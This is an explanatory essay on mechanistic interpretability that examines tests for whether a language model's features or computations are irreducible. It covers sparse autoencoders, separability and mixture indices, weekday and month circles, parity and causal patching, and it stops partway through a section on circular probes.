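# Tests for whether a neural representation or computation is irreducible

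## What does it mean to say that part of a network cannot be split?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare it to reverse engineering a machine and give it three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and check the hypotheses. Mistakes in the first step carry over to the later ones, so someone who cuts the network in the wrong places will end up describing fragments of its parts.

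Researchers who divide a network into parts eventually have to stop, and they may be left with a piece that no method so far has managed to divide. They will then want to know whether the piece is indivisible or whether nobody has yet found the right way to divide it. Researchers have proposed several tests for this, but the tests do not all measure the same property. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable components, now puts more of its effort into near-term safety work. But the question still arises whenever someone explains a network by listing its components.

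### Activations, directions and features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. A list of d numbers is a vector, or a point in a space with d dimensions, and in large models d can reach the tens of thousands. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the vector that matters most here is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum that starts as a learned vector for the token. Each layer reads the residual stream through a linear map, computes something from the result, and adds its output back.

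Layers read from and write to the residual stream only through linear maps, so its individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the network would behave exactly the same. Researchers therefore look at directions, which may run at any angle to the coordinate axes, and at subspaces, which are sets of directions such as a line or a plane. Neurons inside a layer are different because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

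A feature is, loosely, something about the input that the network represents. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a feature broadly as a function that assigns a point, in one or more dimensions, to every input in some subset of all inputs. The feature is active on that subset. Many researchers believe that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Under this hypothesis, called superposition, features lie along nearly perpendicular directions and rarely interfere because few are active at once.

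Superposition would explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things, but the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives other possible causes, such as features whose directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons. Recent work also casts doubt on whether many neurons do respond this way. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If these results hold up, neurons are a better first set of parts than most of the field has assumed, but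 that would not settle whether a particular group of neurons computes something that cannot be split.

The usual tool for finding features in superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by its own fixed direction and adds up the results. A latent is one dictionary entry together with its activation on each input. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a dense latent as one that is active on more than 10% of tokens.

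Rebuilding is imperfect, and researchers usually report the damage as a change in the network's loss. A language model's loss measures how little probability the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next, so lower is better. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE. The loss rose to the level of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

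Another way to learn what a part does is to remove it, or ablate it, and see what changes. Zero ablation sets the part to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and a third kind sets it to its value on another input. The choice matters a lot for a variable that is always active. If the variable is never zero, zeroing it puts the network in a state that no real input produces, and that state causes some of the damage. The mean may also be a value that never occurs, since a bit that is always 1 or −1 can average 0. A value from another input does occur, but it may clash with the rest of the activation.

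### Two questions in one word

The word "irreducible" can describe a representation or a computation. To test whether the representation in a plane of activation space is irreducible, a researcher can plot the activations in that plane over many tokens and check whether the cloud of points divides, for instance into two coordinates that vary independently or into parts that are never active together. This test doesn't require knowing what later layers do with the plane. A computation is irreducible if the function that later layers compute from the plane can't be broken into simpler functions that each need only some of the activations.

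Anthropic (2025) treated representation and computation separately, first identifying features and then the circuits through which they interact. According to Sharkey and colleagues, one limitation of SAEs is that they directly help only with representation. An SAE splits the activations that enter and leave a mechanism, but not the mechanism itself.

Sun and colleagues found latents that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. Such a count is relevant everywhere, since a model has to keep track of how long a sentence has run to predict its full stop. But the count is one number, and if it lies along a single direction, it cannot be divided. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, remark that a one-dimensional factor should always be irreducible. This kind of irreducibility is trivial and doesn't show whether the network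 does anything complicated with the number.

The other example is parity. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) defines it on random bits, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The output is the product of k of these bits, so it is −1 exactly when an odd number of them are −1. As a representation, the k bits can be split into k separate parts because they are independent, but the computation does not split in the same way. Knowing all but one of the k bits gives no information about the output, because the missing bit is equally likely to leave the product unchanged or flip its sign.

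The answer also cannot be a sum of separate contributions from each bit. Suppose the product of two bits a and b were equal to f(a) + g(b) for some functions f and g. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have product 1, so f(1) + g(1) + f(−1) + g(−1) = 2. The inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have product −1, so the same four terms must also add up to −2, which is a contradiction, so no such f and g exist.

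A computation can also be split when the distribution of its variables cannot. Matthes and colleagues build their theory around this possibility. They define factors by their effect on the output and leave open how the factors are distributed. By their simplest criterion, two factors are independent if they affect separate parts of the output, such as separate sets of pixels in an image. For example, a cup and a saucer might always shift together across a set of pictures, with each colouring its own pixels. Their positions are about as dependent as two variables can be, but the cup can be drawn without using the saucer's position.

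A plot of activations cannot show whether the network computes with them jointly. A computation may also need all its inputs without those inputs forming a single feature.

### How often, and how divisible

Something that is always active need not be simple, though the contrast between the position count and parity might suggest otherwise. Density is how often something is active, while indivisibility is whether it resists being split when it is active. Either can occur with or without the other, as four cases show. In these cases, a split can use any rotation of the axes, and it succeeds if it yields independent coordinates or parts that are never active together. This is roughly the standard of Engels and colleagues.

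A feature for the latitude and longitude of place names, for example, is rare because it is active only on names of places, and divisible because its two coordinates might vary independently. A feature for days of the week is also rare but apparently indivisible. In GPT-2, an early language model, the weekday names sit in order around a circle. Independent coordinates would fill out a rectangular grid, and seven points on a circle don't do this however the axes are rotated.

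A representation that is always active can be divisible. Suppose every token has a value in a plane, and the values follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, the bell curve extended to a plane. Engels and colleagues note that some rotation always makes the coordinates of such a distribution independent. The vectors that GPT-2 learned for token positions are also always active, since every token has a position, but they are indivisible. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these vectors form a helix. An ideal helix is a thin curve winding through three dimensions. Independent coordinates would produce a whole block of combinations, and the helix fills very little of that block, so no rotation can separate it into independent parts.

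The helix represents only the token's position, which is a single number. It is irreducible in three dimensions if we may only rotate the axes, but if we may also unwind the curve, it reduces to one coordinate that counts from the first token to the last. Whether the representation is irreducible therefore depends on which kinds of split are permitted.

SAEs provide a smaller example. Sun and colleagues found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so that two latents together represent one line. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so the dictionary needs one entry for each half of the line. The line therefore counts as two parts if parts are dictionary entries, but as one if parts are what a rotation can separate.

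### What a verdict depends on

Whether a polynomial is irreducible depends on which coefficients are allowed. The polynomial x² − 2 cannot be factored with whole-number coefficients, but it factors as (x − √2)(x + √2) if all real numbers are allowed. Mathematicians therefore state which coefficients they allow when they call a polynomial irreducible. Tests on neural networks similarly need to specify the kind of split, as well as the data, the measure of success and the tolerance.

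Whether a network seems divisible can depend on the kind of split tested. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which process an input one step at a time, on 11 cognitive tasks. They looked for separate parts of the network's state for two of these tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They then zeroed each part at every step and scored how selectively this damaged one task and spared the other. In a network whose neurons apply the smooth function tanh, assigning whole neurons to tasks by how much each neuron varied with each task scored 0.00. A search for a better assignment reached only 0.08, so a researcher who tested only whole neurons would have concluded that the network was indivisible. Allowing rotations raised the score to 0.37, and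 allowing more general linear maps raised it to 0.47.

Parity, the standard example of a joint computation, can also be split if sequential steps are allowed. Kim and Suzuki arrange it as a tree of two-bit products. For eight bits, they multiply four pairs, then multiply the four results in two pairs, then multiply the last two, which makes seven products in all. They proved that a broad class of gradient-based training methods cannot learn parity from the final answer alone in any reasonable number of steps when the number of relevant bits grows with the input. When the training signal includes the intermediate products, their one-layer transformer learns parity in a single update. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a similarly favourable result for parity over all the input bits.

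Even the product of two bits can be split in the right way. Kim and Suzuki's transformer computes it by averaging the bits and then applying a fixed curve that sends 0 to −1 and both 1 and −1 to 1. If the bits agree, their average is 1 or −1 and the output is 1; if they differ, the average is 0 and the output is −1. Before the curve, the bits' contributions add. The proof above that no sum of separate contributions gives the product still holds, but it applies to the output, after the curve. A researcher who measured the same circuit before the curve would find no interaction between the bits.

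A test for whether a representation is irreducible has to restrict which splits it allows, because if every split were allowed, no representation would count as irreducible. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) recounts a theorem of Hyvärinen and Pajunen that any random vector with a positive density is a nonlinear function of independent variables. For example, height and weight are strongly related, but we can replace each person's weight with a percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two together still determine the weight. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) adds that one can first transform the data in any way and then apply the same method, so there are endless such splits and no reason in the data to prefer one. A noisy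 circle of weekdays could be split this way too.

Whether something counts as divisible also depends, less obviously, on the data used to test it. Engels and colleagues judge a feature only on tokens where it is active. Weekday names are rare, so if one kept all the other tokens, with the feature at zero, nearly every point would sit in the same spot. The data would then look like a mixture of a circle and a single point, and the feature would count as divisible. So would almost any rare feature, simply because it is rare. Computations are just as sensitive to the data. If one of two bits never changes, their parity is just the other bit or its reverse, and computing it no longer requires combining the two.

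Researchers use different tests for whether a split has succeeded. Engels and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one group of coordinates reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the groups are independent. Saha and colleagues use damage to performance. These tests can disagree. The bits of a parity problem pass the first test because they are independent, but removing any one of them ruins the output. Real activations never separate cleanly, so researchers must also choose how much dependence to allow between parts. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that starts from many small subspaces and merges two of them when their mutual information exceeds a threshold. With a higher threshold, fewer pairs qualify for merging, so the same network can end up with more parts.

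Even with these four things fixed, irreducibility is harder to show than reducibility. Something is reducible if a single split of the permitted kind succeeds on the stated data within the tolerance, so showing that it is irreducible requires ruling out every such split. This is feasible in a plane because there is only one angle to vary, and Engels and colleagues sweep through it. Rotations of a ten-dimensional subspace have 45 independent angles, so a researcher has to rely on a search that may miss the best split.

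A search for a way to split a network can miss the best split, as results from Saha and colleagues show. In their second network, which used a different activation function, the split found by rotation scored 0.73 and the one found with general linear maps scored 0.70. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear split must score at least as well as the best rotation. The training procedure, which did not optimise this score directly, had therefore missed a better linear split. This did not change the conclusion, because both splits succeeded. If both scores had been close to zero, however, the same shortfall could have been mistaken for evidence that the network had no parts.

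## Do the activations fall into independent or alternating parts?

The standard that Engels and colleagues set for a successful split, independent coordinates or parts that are never active together, has an exact form.

The definition starts from a feature f with values in d dimensions. A permitted split rotates the d coordinates, shifts them by a constant, and divides them into a part a with the first k numbers and a part b with the other d − k. The feature is separable if some split gives p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), which means that a and b are independent. It is a mixture if, for some split, b is exactly zero on a share w of the inputs, where 0 < w < 1, and the remaining inputs occupy a region that does not overlap with the first. A feature is reducible if it is separable or a mixture, and irreducible otherwise. All the probabilities refer only to inputs on which the feature is active.

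Each condition excludes something that Engels and colleagues did not want to count as a single feature. The first is meant to split unrelated facts that always occur together, such as latitude and longitude. The second splits a one-hot code for dog breeds, which gives each breed its own axis and uses one axis at a time.

Statisticians had already used "irreducible" in a similar sense. *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (Theis, 2006) calls a random vector irreducible if it contains no independent component of lower dimension. This definition has no mixture condition, and it allows any invertible linear map, whereas Engels and colleagues allow only rotations. It also comes with a theorem that a random vector with finite covariance and no independent, normally distributed part divides into irreducible parts in exactly one way, apart from the order of the parts and the choice of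 axes within each. Under these assumptions, the parts do not depend on the algorithm used to find them. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) also makes irreducibility the key condition for uniqueness. Engels and colleagues offer no uniqueness theorem for their own definition.

### The two indices

To allow for degrees of reducibility, Engels and colleagues replaced each condition with a number. The separability index is

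S(f) = min I(a; b),

where the minimum runs over all permitted splits and I is mutual information, here in bits. It is also the extra code length per point that one pays for encoding a and b separately.

The mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] ),

where the maximum runs over all directions v and offsets c. In a plane, the points with v · f + c = 0 form a line, and the inequality selects the points in a narrow band around it. The square root makes the band widen with the spread of the data, so enlarging the whole cloud changes nothing. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

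They estimate both indices only in two dimensions. For separability, they centre the cloud, rescale it, and try 1,000 angles. At each angle they clip the points to a 6 by 6 square, count them in a 40 by 40 grid, and compute the mutual information from the counts. For the mixture index, they improve v and c in small steps by gradient descent. A point is either in the band or outside it, which gives gradient descent no slope to use, so they start with a soft-edged band and sharpen its edges over 10,000 steps. The procedure may settle on a band that is not the best one, which makes the estimate too low and the feature look less like a mixture than it is.

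### Seven points on a circle

An idealised weekday feature illustrates what the indices measure. It consists of seven equally likely points, evenly spaced on a circle, with no noise. For most rotations of the circle, no two points share a horizontal or vertical coordinate, so either coordinate identifies the day, and the mutual information between the two is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits.

Rotation lowers the mutual information only if it makes some points share a coordinate. If the horizontal axis runs through one point and the centre, the other six points form three mirror-image pairs, and the points in each pair share a horizontal coordinate. That coordinate takes four values, with probabilities 1/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 2/7. Its entropy, the average number of bits needed to state it, is log₂ 7 − 6/7, or about 1.95 bits. The vertical coordinate still identifies the day, and therefore the horizontal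 coordinate, so the mutual information is also 1.95 bits. Pairing the points along both axes would require two perpendicular lines of symmetry. The heptagon's lines of symmetry are 180/7 degrees apart, and 90 is not a multiple of that, so 1.95 bits is the minimum.

The mixture index is easier to work out. A line through any two of the points holds 2/7 of the data, about 29%, and a band around it with ε = 0.1 is too narrow to include a third. On a circle of radius 1, three neighbouring points need a strip about 0.38 wide, but the band there is only about 0.22 wide.

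The line through two points also shows a problem with the strict definition. Rotating and shifting the plane so that this line becomes b = 0 makes b zero on 2/7 of the inputs and non-zero on the other 5/7, which fits the mixture condition. Read literally, the condition makes any plane feature with finitely many values reducible. Engels and colleagues state the definition for probability densities, which isolated points do not have, so it does not strictly apply to ideal weekdays. The index still distinguishes ideal weekdays from a one-hot code, but only by degree. If a one-hot code puts seven equally common dog breeds on seven axes, a single hyperplane holds six of the seven points, or 86% of the data.

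The same calculations for other ideal clouds give the following values.

| Cloud | Separability index | Mixture index (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points on a circle | 0 bits | 50% |
| 7 points on a circle | 1.95 bits | 29% |
| 12 points on a circle | 1.58 bits | 25% |
| Continuous circle | infinite | 22% |
| Two-dimensional normal distribution | 0 bits | 8% |

Having few distinct values raises the mixture index, because a line can then hold a large share of the data. The effect on separability is erratic. Four evenly spaced points form a square, whose corners can be described by two independent bits, so a perfect cycle of four equally common seasons would count as reducible. Twelve points score lower than seven because a regular twelve-sided figure has perpendicular lines of symmetry and a seven-sided one doesn't. On a continuous circle, one coordinate determines the other except for its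 sign, so the true mutual information is infinite and any finite estimate depends on the size of the grid cells.

Engels and colleagues point out that a continuous feature would have a lower mixture index, and they looked for continuity in Mistral 7B, an open language model. They gave it phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In the plane of the weekday names, the early phrases shifted towards the previous day and the late phrases towards the next one. The circle therefore has meaningful positions between the days, even if weekday names alone rarely fall there.

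### The search in GPT-2

Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping SAE latents by decoder direction, which doesn't require knowing in advance what the candidates represent. The sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from using just two latents to span the plane of a circle, because both would have to be active on most of the circle's points. A large dictionary is more likely to place many latents around the circle, each covering a short arc. Neighbouring latents then have similar decoder directions, so they should fall into the same group. In a synthetic test with two circles in perpendicular planes, this procedure recovered both almost exactly.

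In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, they sorted about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's latents alone, leaving out tokens on which none of those latents was active. They then found the principal components of the rebuilt activations (the directions of greatest variance, in descending order) and projected the activations onto the planes of components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. A cluster's score on each index is the average over these four planes.

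They had already inspected about half of the clusters by eye and picked out circles for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index, these three came 9th, 28th and 15th respectively. They also tried ranking the clusters on each index separately and scoring each cluster by the smaller of its two ranks, which put the three at 8th, 105th and 12th. Weekdays and years barely moved, but months fell 77 places, and the definition doesn't specify how to combine the two indices.

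Three circles chosen beforehand are unlikely to all rank in the top 3% by chance, so the indices respond to something the circles share. The meaning of a high score is much less clear for a cluster that nobody has interpreted. Under the first ranking, the top 28 clusters include 25 besides the three circles, and Engels and colleagues say they do not know whether they failed to interpret some high-scoring features. They also had no set of clusters known to be divisible, which they would have needed to estimate how often the test is wrong. In a similar search in Mistral 7B, they inspected roughly 2,000 of about 2,700 clusters and found weekdays and months again, but no other clear case.

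Later work suggests that the clustering step loses candidates before the indices are computed. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) took three latents each for colours, days and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B and tested which similarity measures would sort the nine back into their three groups. Similarity of decoder directions failed. Latents that span a plane may be nearly perpendicular, and latents that cover different stretches of a curve need not point the same way. Measures based on which latents are active together did better.

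One of these measures comes from the Ising model in physics. It gives each latent a term for how often it is active, and each pair of latents a coupling for any co-activation that their individual rates don't explain. A latent that is active almost everywhere gets a large rate term and weak couplings, so it isn't placed in a group just because it is active often. With this method, Bhalla and colleagues recovered known structures for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still call such grouping unreliable, because many latents respond to a mixture of things. The test was also small, with only nine latents.

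### Clouds that look separable

A low separability index shows that some rotation produces independent coordinates, but not that the network stores those coordinates as separate features. For example, if the activations are normally distributed and rescaled to have equal spread in all directions, their coordinates are independent under every rotation, so the index is low even though no particular axes stand out.

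Only the normal distribution has this property, by a theorem of Darmois and Skitovich that *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* restates. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums must be normal. So if a plane holds two independent features that are not normal, only one pair of axes separates them, and finding those axes is informative.

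Sums of many small independent contributions tend towards a normal distribution, whatever each contribution looks like. If a hundred small, independent circular features are all active at once and contribute to the same plane, their sum is close to normal and its separability index is close to zero, even though each feature is irreducible. The plane therefore counts as reducible, although splitting it into independent parts recovers none of the hundred features.

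Activations in language models seem to behave this way. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) found that activations in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base look closer to normal along random directions than along the decoder directions of SAEs, so a plane chosen at random will tend to look separable. Engels and colleagues reduce the problem by rebuilding activations from one cluster at a time, which removes most of the other contributions.

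### Clouds that look joined

Allowing only rotations can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose latitude and longitude vary independently and evenly, but the network represents them along directions 60 degrees apart. The points then fill a parallelogram, which no rotation can turn into a rectangle. With one axis along a side, the two coordinates have about 0.36 bits of mutual information. Engels and colleagues describe 0.37 bits as a medium value for one of their synthetic point clouds.

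The usual remedy is to whiten the data first, which means stretching the cloud until its variance is the same in every direction. The parallelogram becomes a square, and a rotation can then line up its sides with the axes. Theis does this, as do Liu and Han. Engels and colleagues instead divide the whole cloud by a single number, which doesn't change its shape.

Dependence in the data is harder to correct for. Two variables may be dependent because the network combines them or because they are correlated in the text, and the index is the same either way. Even latitude and longitude would probably fail the test on real place names, since land doesn't fill a rectangle on the map and writers mention some regions far more than others.

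Variables that are always active have the same problem. Some dense latents track the distance from the start of the sentence, and others track the distance from the start of the paragraph. The first distance can never exceed the second, so a plot of one against the other fills at most a triangle. If the points were spread evenly over the triangle, the two distances would have about 0.44 bits of mutual information, and no rotation would make them independent. The pair would look joined even if the network wrote the distances along separate directions and never used them together.

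Networks can represent dependent variables separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences that five hidden processes generated together. In one experiment, each process depended on the outputs of those before it, so their states were correlated. However, an observer who knew the tokens could track each process separately without losing any information. The transformers learned to represent the processes in perpendicular subspaces. A test based on mutual information would still detect the correlation between those subspaces and could count them as one feature.

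Correlated data can also produce a circle from features that are separate inputs. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of which words occur in a passage. Each word in the 10,000-word vocabulary was a separate yes-or-no input, and the network compressed these inputs to 1,000 dimensions. The directions it learned for the twelve months still formed a circle when projected onto their two main components. January appears in passages with December and February more often than with August, and the network saved capacity by giving related words overlapping directions.

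A linear readout could still recover the presence of each month, explaining 98% of its variance. That would be impossible if all twelve directions lay in one plane, so the plot had hidden most of the arrangement. Prieto and colleagues contrast such features with ones that encode a value, such as the sine and cosine of an angle. Networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, form circles of this second kind even when no inputs are correlated. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches how often its features occur together. Month names occur together in a cyclical pattern, so the month circle in GPT-2 could have either origin. Engels and colleagues moved a model's activation around a circle and observed its answers, and those experiments are better evidence on this question than any plot.

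### Scores without a threshold

Even when neither problem arises, someone has to choose the score above which a cloud of points counts as a mixture. Engels and colleagues concede that their indices give a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility. They judged a synthetic cloud with 17.84% of its points in the best band unlikely to be a mixture, and one with 25.90% likely to be a mixture. Assuming the same ε, any threshold between these values would wrongly classify the ideal weekday circle, at 29%, as a mixture.

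The estimate of mutual information also depends on sample size. Random variation in the counts looks like dependence, so a grid gives a positive value even for independent data. If the points fill the whole 40 by 40 grid, this error is, by a standard approximation, 39 × 39 / (2N) nats for N points, or about 0.11 bits for 10,000 points. Rare features have fewer points, so their errors tend to be larger, which makes them look harder to separate. Ranking the clusters avoids choosing a threshold, but the top 20 may not contain anything irreducible.

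### Beyond the plane

The indices are defined for any number of dimensions, but averaging over planes can give a different answer from the full calculation. With parity, for example, the first two coordinates are random bits, each 1 or −1, and the third is their product. Any two of the three coordinates are independent, so the separability index is zero in all three coordinate planes. In three dimensions, the four possible points form a tetrahedron, and the mutual information between a line and the remaining plane is at least 0.81 bits under every rotation. The projections therefore make the cloud look separable when it isn't. The cloud is still reducible, because three of its four points lie on one plane, which makes it a mixture.

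Features that need more than two dimensions may well be common. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes autoencoders whose latents can each cover several directions, and reports that most of the composite latents in layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 needed about five dimensions to capture them well. Engels and colleagues list higher-dimensional features as one possible reason they found so few.

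For full-dimensional activations, the classical method is independent component analysis (ICA), which whitens the data and then searches for the rotation whose coordinates are least normally distributed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) names two obstacles. Classical ICA assumes as many features as dimensions, but superposition implies more. The features also may not be independent. Liu and Han nevertheless found ICA competitive with public SAEs at predicting concepts from a few coordinates.

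ICA returns single directions, however, and does not indicate which of them belong together. Theis mixed an irreducible two-dimensional component with a one-dimensional one and ran three ICA algorithms 100 times. None of the runs recovered the original mixing matrix, but two of the algorithms found the correct plane and line. To identify which directions belong together, Theis added a step that groups them afterwards, using the statistical dependence that remains between them.

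*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* looks for whole subspaces from the start. Its method, neighbor distance minimization, learns a rotation of the entire activation space and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. It chooses the rotation to minimize the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour within each block. Smaller distances correspond to lower entropy within a block. The total dependence among the blocks equals the sum of their entropies minus the entropy of the whole space. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the blocks' entropies makes the blocks more independent. The argument is approximate because entropy depends on the logarithms of the distances, while the method minimizes the distances themselves.

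In a toy network that compressed two groups of 20 features into 12 dimensions, the method found the two correct six-dimensional subspaces. For GPT-2 Small, the evaluation used five pieces of information whose role was already known, such as the previous token or the name of the subject. It measured how concentrated the effect of patching each one was in a single block, from 0 for evenly spread to nearly 1 for fully concentrated. The method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by clustering SAE latents and 0.21 for a random rotation. However, the clustered latents scored higher on two of the five tests before any adjustment for the size or variance of the blocks.

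The method's smallest blocks have 32 dimensions, so it could not isolate a two-dimensional plane that represents the weekdays. It also cannot show that a block is irreducible, because it merges blocks but does not test whether they can be split further.

It also treats alternation the opposite way from Engels and colleagues. The previous token can be "the" or "under" but never both, and the method aims to put all such alternatives into one subspace, which the paper likens to a single irreducible feature. A one-hot code for the previous token is reducible under the mixture condition because its values never occur together. Bhalla and colleagues also treat strong mutual exclusion between latents as a sign that they cover parts of one shape. The previous token counts as one variable if a part is defined as something that takes one value at a time, but as thousands of features if a part is anything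 that can be active alone. The activations are the same in either case, so measuring their distribution can't settle which description to use.

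## Does the network use a subspace as one unit?

Engels and colleagues list as a limitation that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based". Two networks could place the weekdays at the same seven points, and so get the same two indices, even if one network's later layers used the angle and the other's used only the horizontal coordinate. GPT-2's representations of weekdays and months lie on circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 about months. To find out whether a network uses a plane as a unit, one has to change the activations in the plane and see what happens to the output.

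### A causal definition

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues give an alternative definition based on patching. It uses a fixed set of prompts and a function h that turns the network's output into an answer, such as the weekday with the highest logit. A logit is the score a network gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. xⱼ is the activation on prompt j, and M is everything the network computes from it. A projection P keeps the part of an activation that lies in some subspace, and I − P keeps the rest.

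The subspace is a representation space if, for every pair of prompts j and k,

h(M((I − P)xⱼ + Pxₖ)) = h(M(xₖ)).

In other words, patching this subspace alone from prompt k into prompt j always transfers the answer. The whole activation space passes trivially, so the next step is to look for the smallest one: a representation space is minimal if no other has fewer dimensions. Finally, a representation space is reducible if it divides into two perpendicular subspaces, with projections P₁ and P₂, that are both representation spaces and satisfy

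h(M(P₁x) + M(P₂x)) = h(M(P₁x + P₂x)).

This means that running the network on each part alone and adding the logits gives the same answer as running it on both parts at once.

Because both parts must be representation spaces, each must transfer the whole answer by itself. The definition can therefore only divide a space into redundant copies, and a minimal space can never be reducible. Latitude and longitude, the standard example of a divisible pair under the statistical definition, count as irreducible if the task is to name the city at a location. Patching only the latitude often gives the wrong city, even if later layers process the two coordinates in separate circuits. Keeping only the condition on added logits would avoid this problem.

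Engels and colleagues had a different reason for not making this their main definition. The definition requires a specific set of prompts, and they wanted to search for features without knowing in advance what the features represent.

### The meaning in group theory

They also connect the causal definition to group theory, where "irreducible" has an older meaning. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. For weekdays, "k days later" becomes a rotation of the plane by k × 360/7 degrees. The representation is reducible if every matrix maps the same smaller subspace, other than the origin, to itself. Rotating by about 51 degrees moves every line through the centre, so the weekday plane is irreducible. Rotating by 180 degrees maps each of these lines to itself, which is why odd and even need only one dimension.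 As with polynomials, reducibility depends on which numbers are allowed. With complex numbers, the weekday plane splits into two lines.

Engels and colleagues call the corresponding split a tensor product, but the standard notion is a direct sum. The dimensions of the parts add up in a direct sum, as they do when P₁ + P₂ = P, but multiply in a tensor product.

Irreducibility in this sense means that neither coordinate can be updated on its own. After a rotation by δ, the new horizontal coordinate of the point (cos θ, sin θ) is cos θ cos δ − sin θ sin δ, which depends on both old coordinates. But for a fixed δ, this is a sum of two terms, each computed from only one old coordinate. A plane can therefore be irreducible under the rotation group even when the arithmetic done on it can be split into separate calculations for each coordinate.

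### Reading one angle and adding two

Suppose a network stores a weekday as the point (cos θ, sin θ) and gives the day at angle φ the logit

cos(θ − φ) = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ.

The stored day gets the highest logit. The readout is linear because cos φ and sin φ are fixed weights for each day, so each logit is the sum of a contribution from the horizontal coordinate and one from the vertical.

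The network's answer cannot be split by coordinate in the same way. With Monday at 0 degrees and Thursday at 154, patching only the horizontal coordinate from a Thursday prompt into a Monday prompt moves the point to 180 degrees, where Thursday and Friday have equal logits. Patching only the vertical coordinate leaves Monday with the largest logit. Neither coordinate is a representation space, so the plane is irreducible under the causal definition. The coordinates act jointly only because the last step picks the largest logit.

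Adding two angles is different. To find the day that is β after α, the network needs logits such as

cos(α + β − φ) = (cos α cos β − sin α sin β) cos φ + (sin α cos β + cos α sin β) sin φ.

Every term multiplies a coordinate of α by a coordinate of β, and no sum f(α) + g(β) can replace these products. If each angle is either 0 or 180 degrees and φ is 0, the formula gives the product of two signs, which is two-bit parity, so the earlier proof that parity cannot be written as such a sum applies.

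With β fixed, the logit is one number times cos α plus another number times sin α, so it still divides between the two coordinates of the plane that holds α. The combination of α with β is the part that cannot be divided. An experiment that moves α around its circle while holding β fixed cannot detect that indivisibility, however well it works.

### Moving a model around the circle

Engels and colleagues gave language models two tasks, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B, another open model, answered 29 and 143 correctly, respectively. Yet both models failed at plain modular addition such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

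To find the circle, they took the activations at the token for the starting day or month and kept the top five principal components. They then fitted a linear map, the circular probe, from these five numbers to the ideal position of each day or month on a unit circle. To intervene, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over the task. They determined the new position from the label alone, not from an activation on another prompt.

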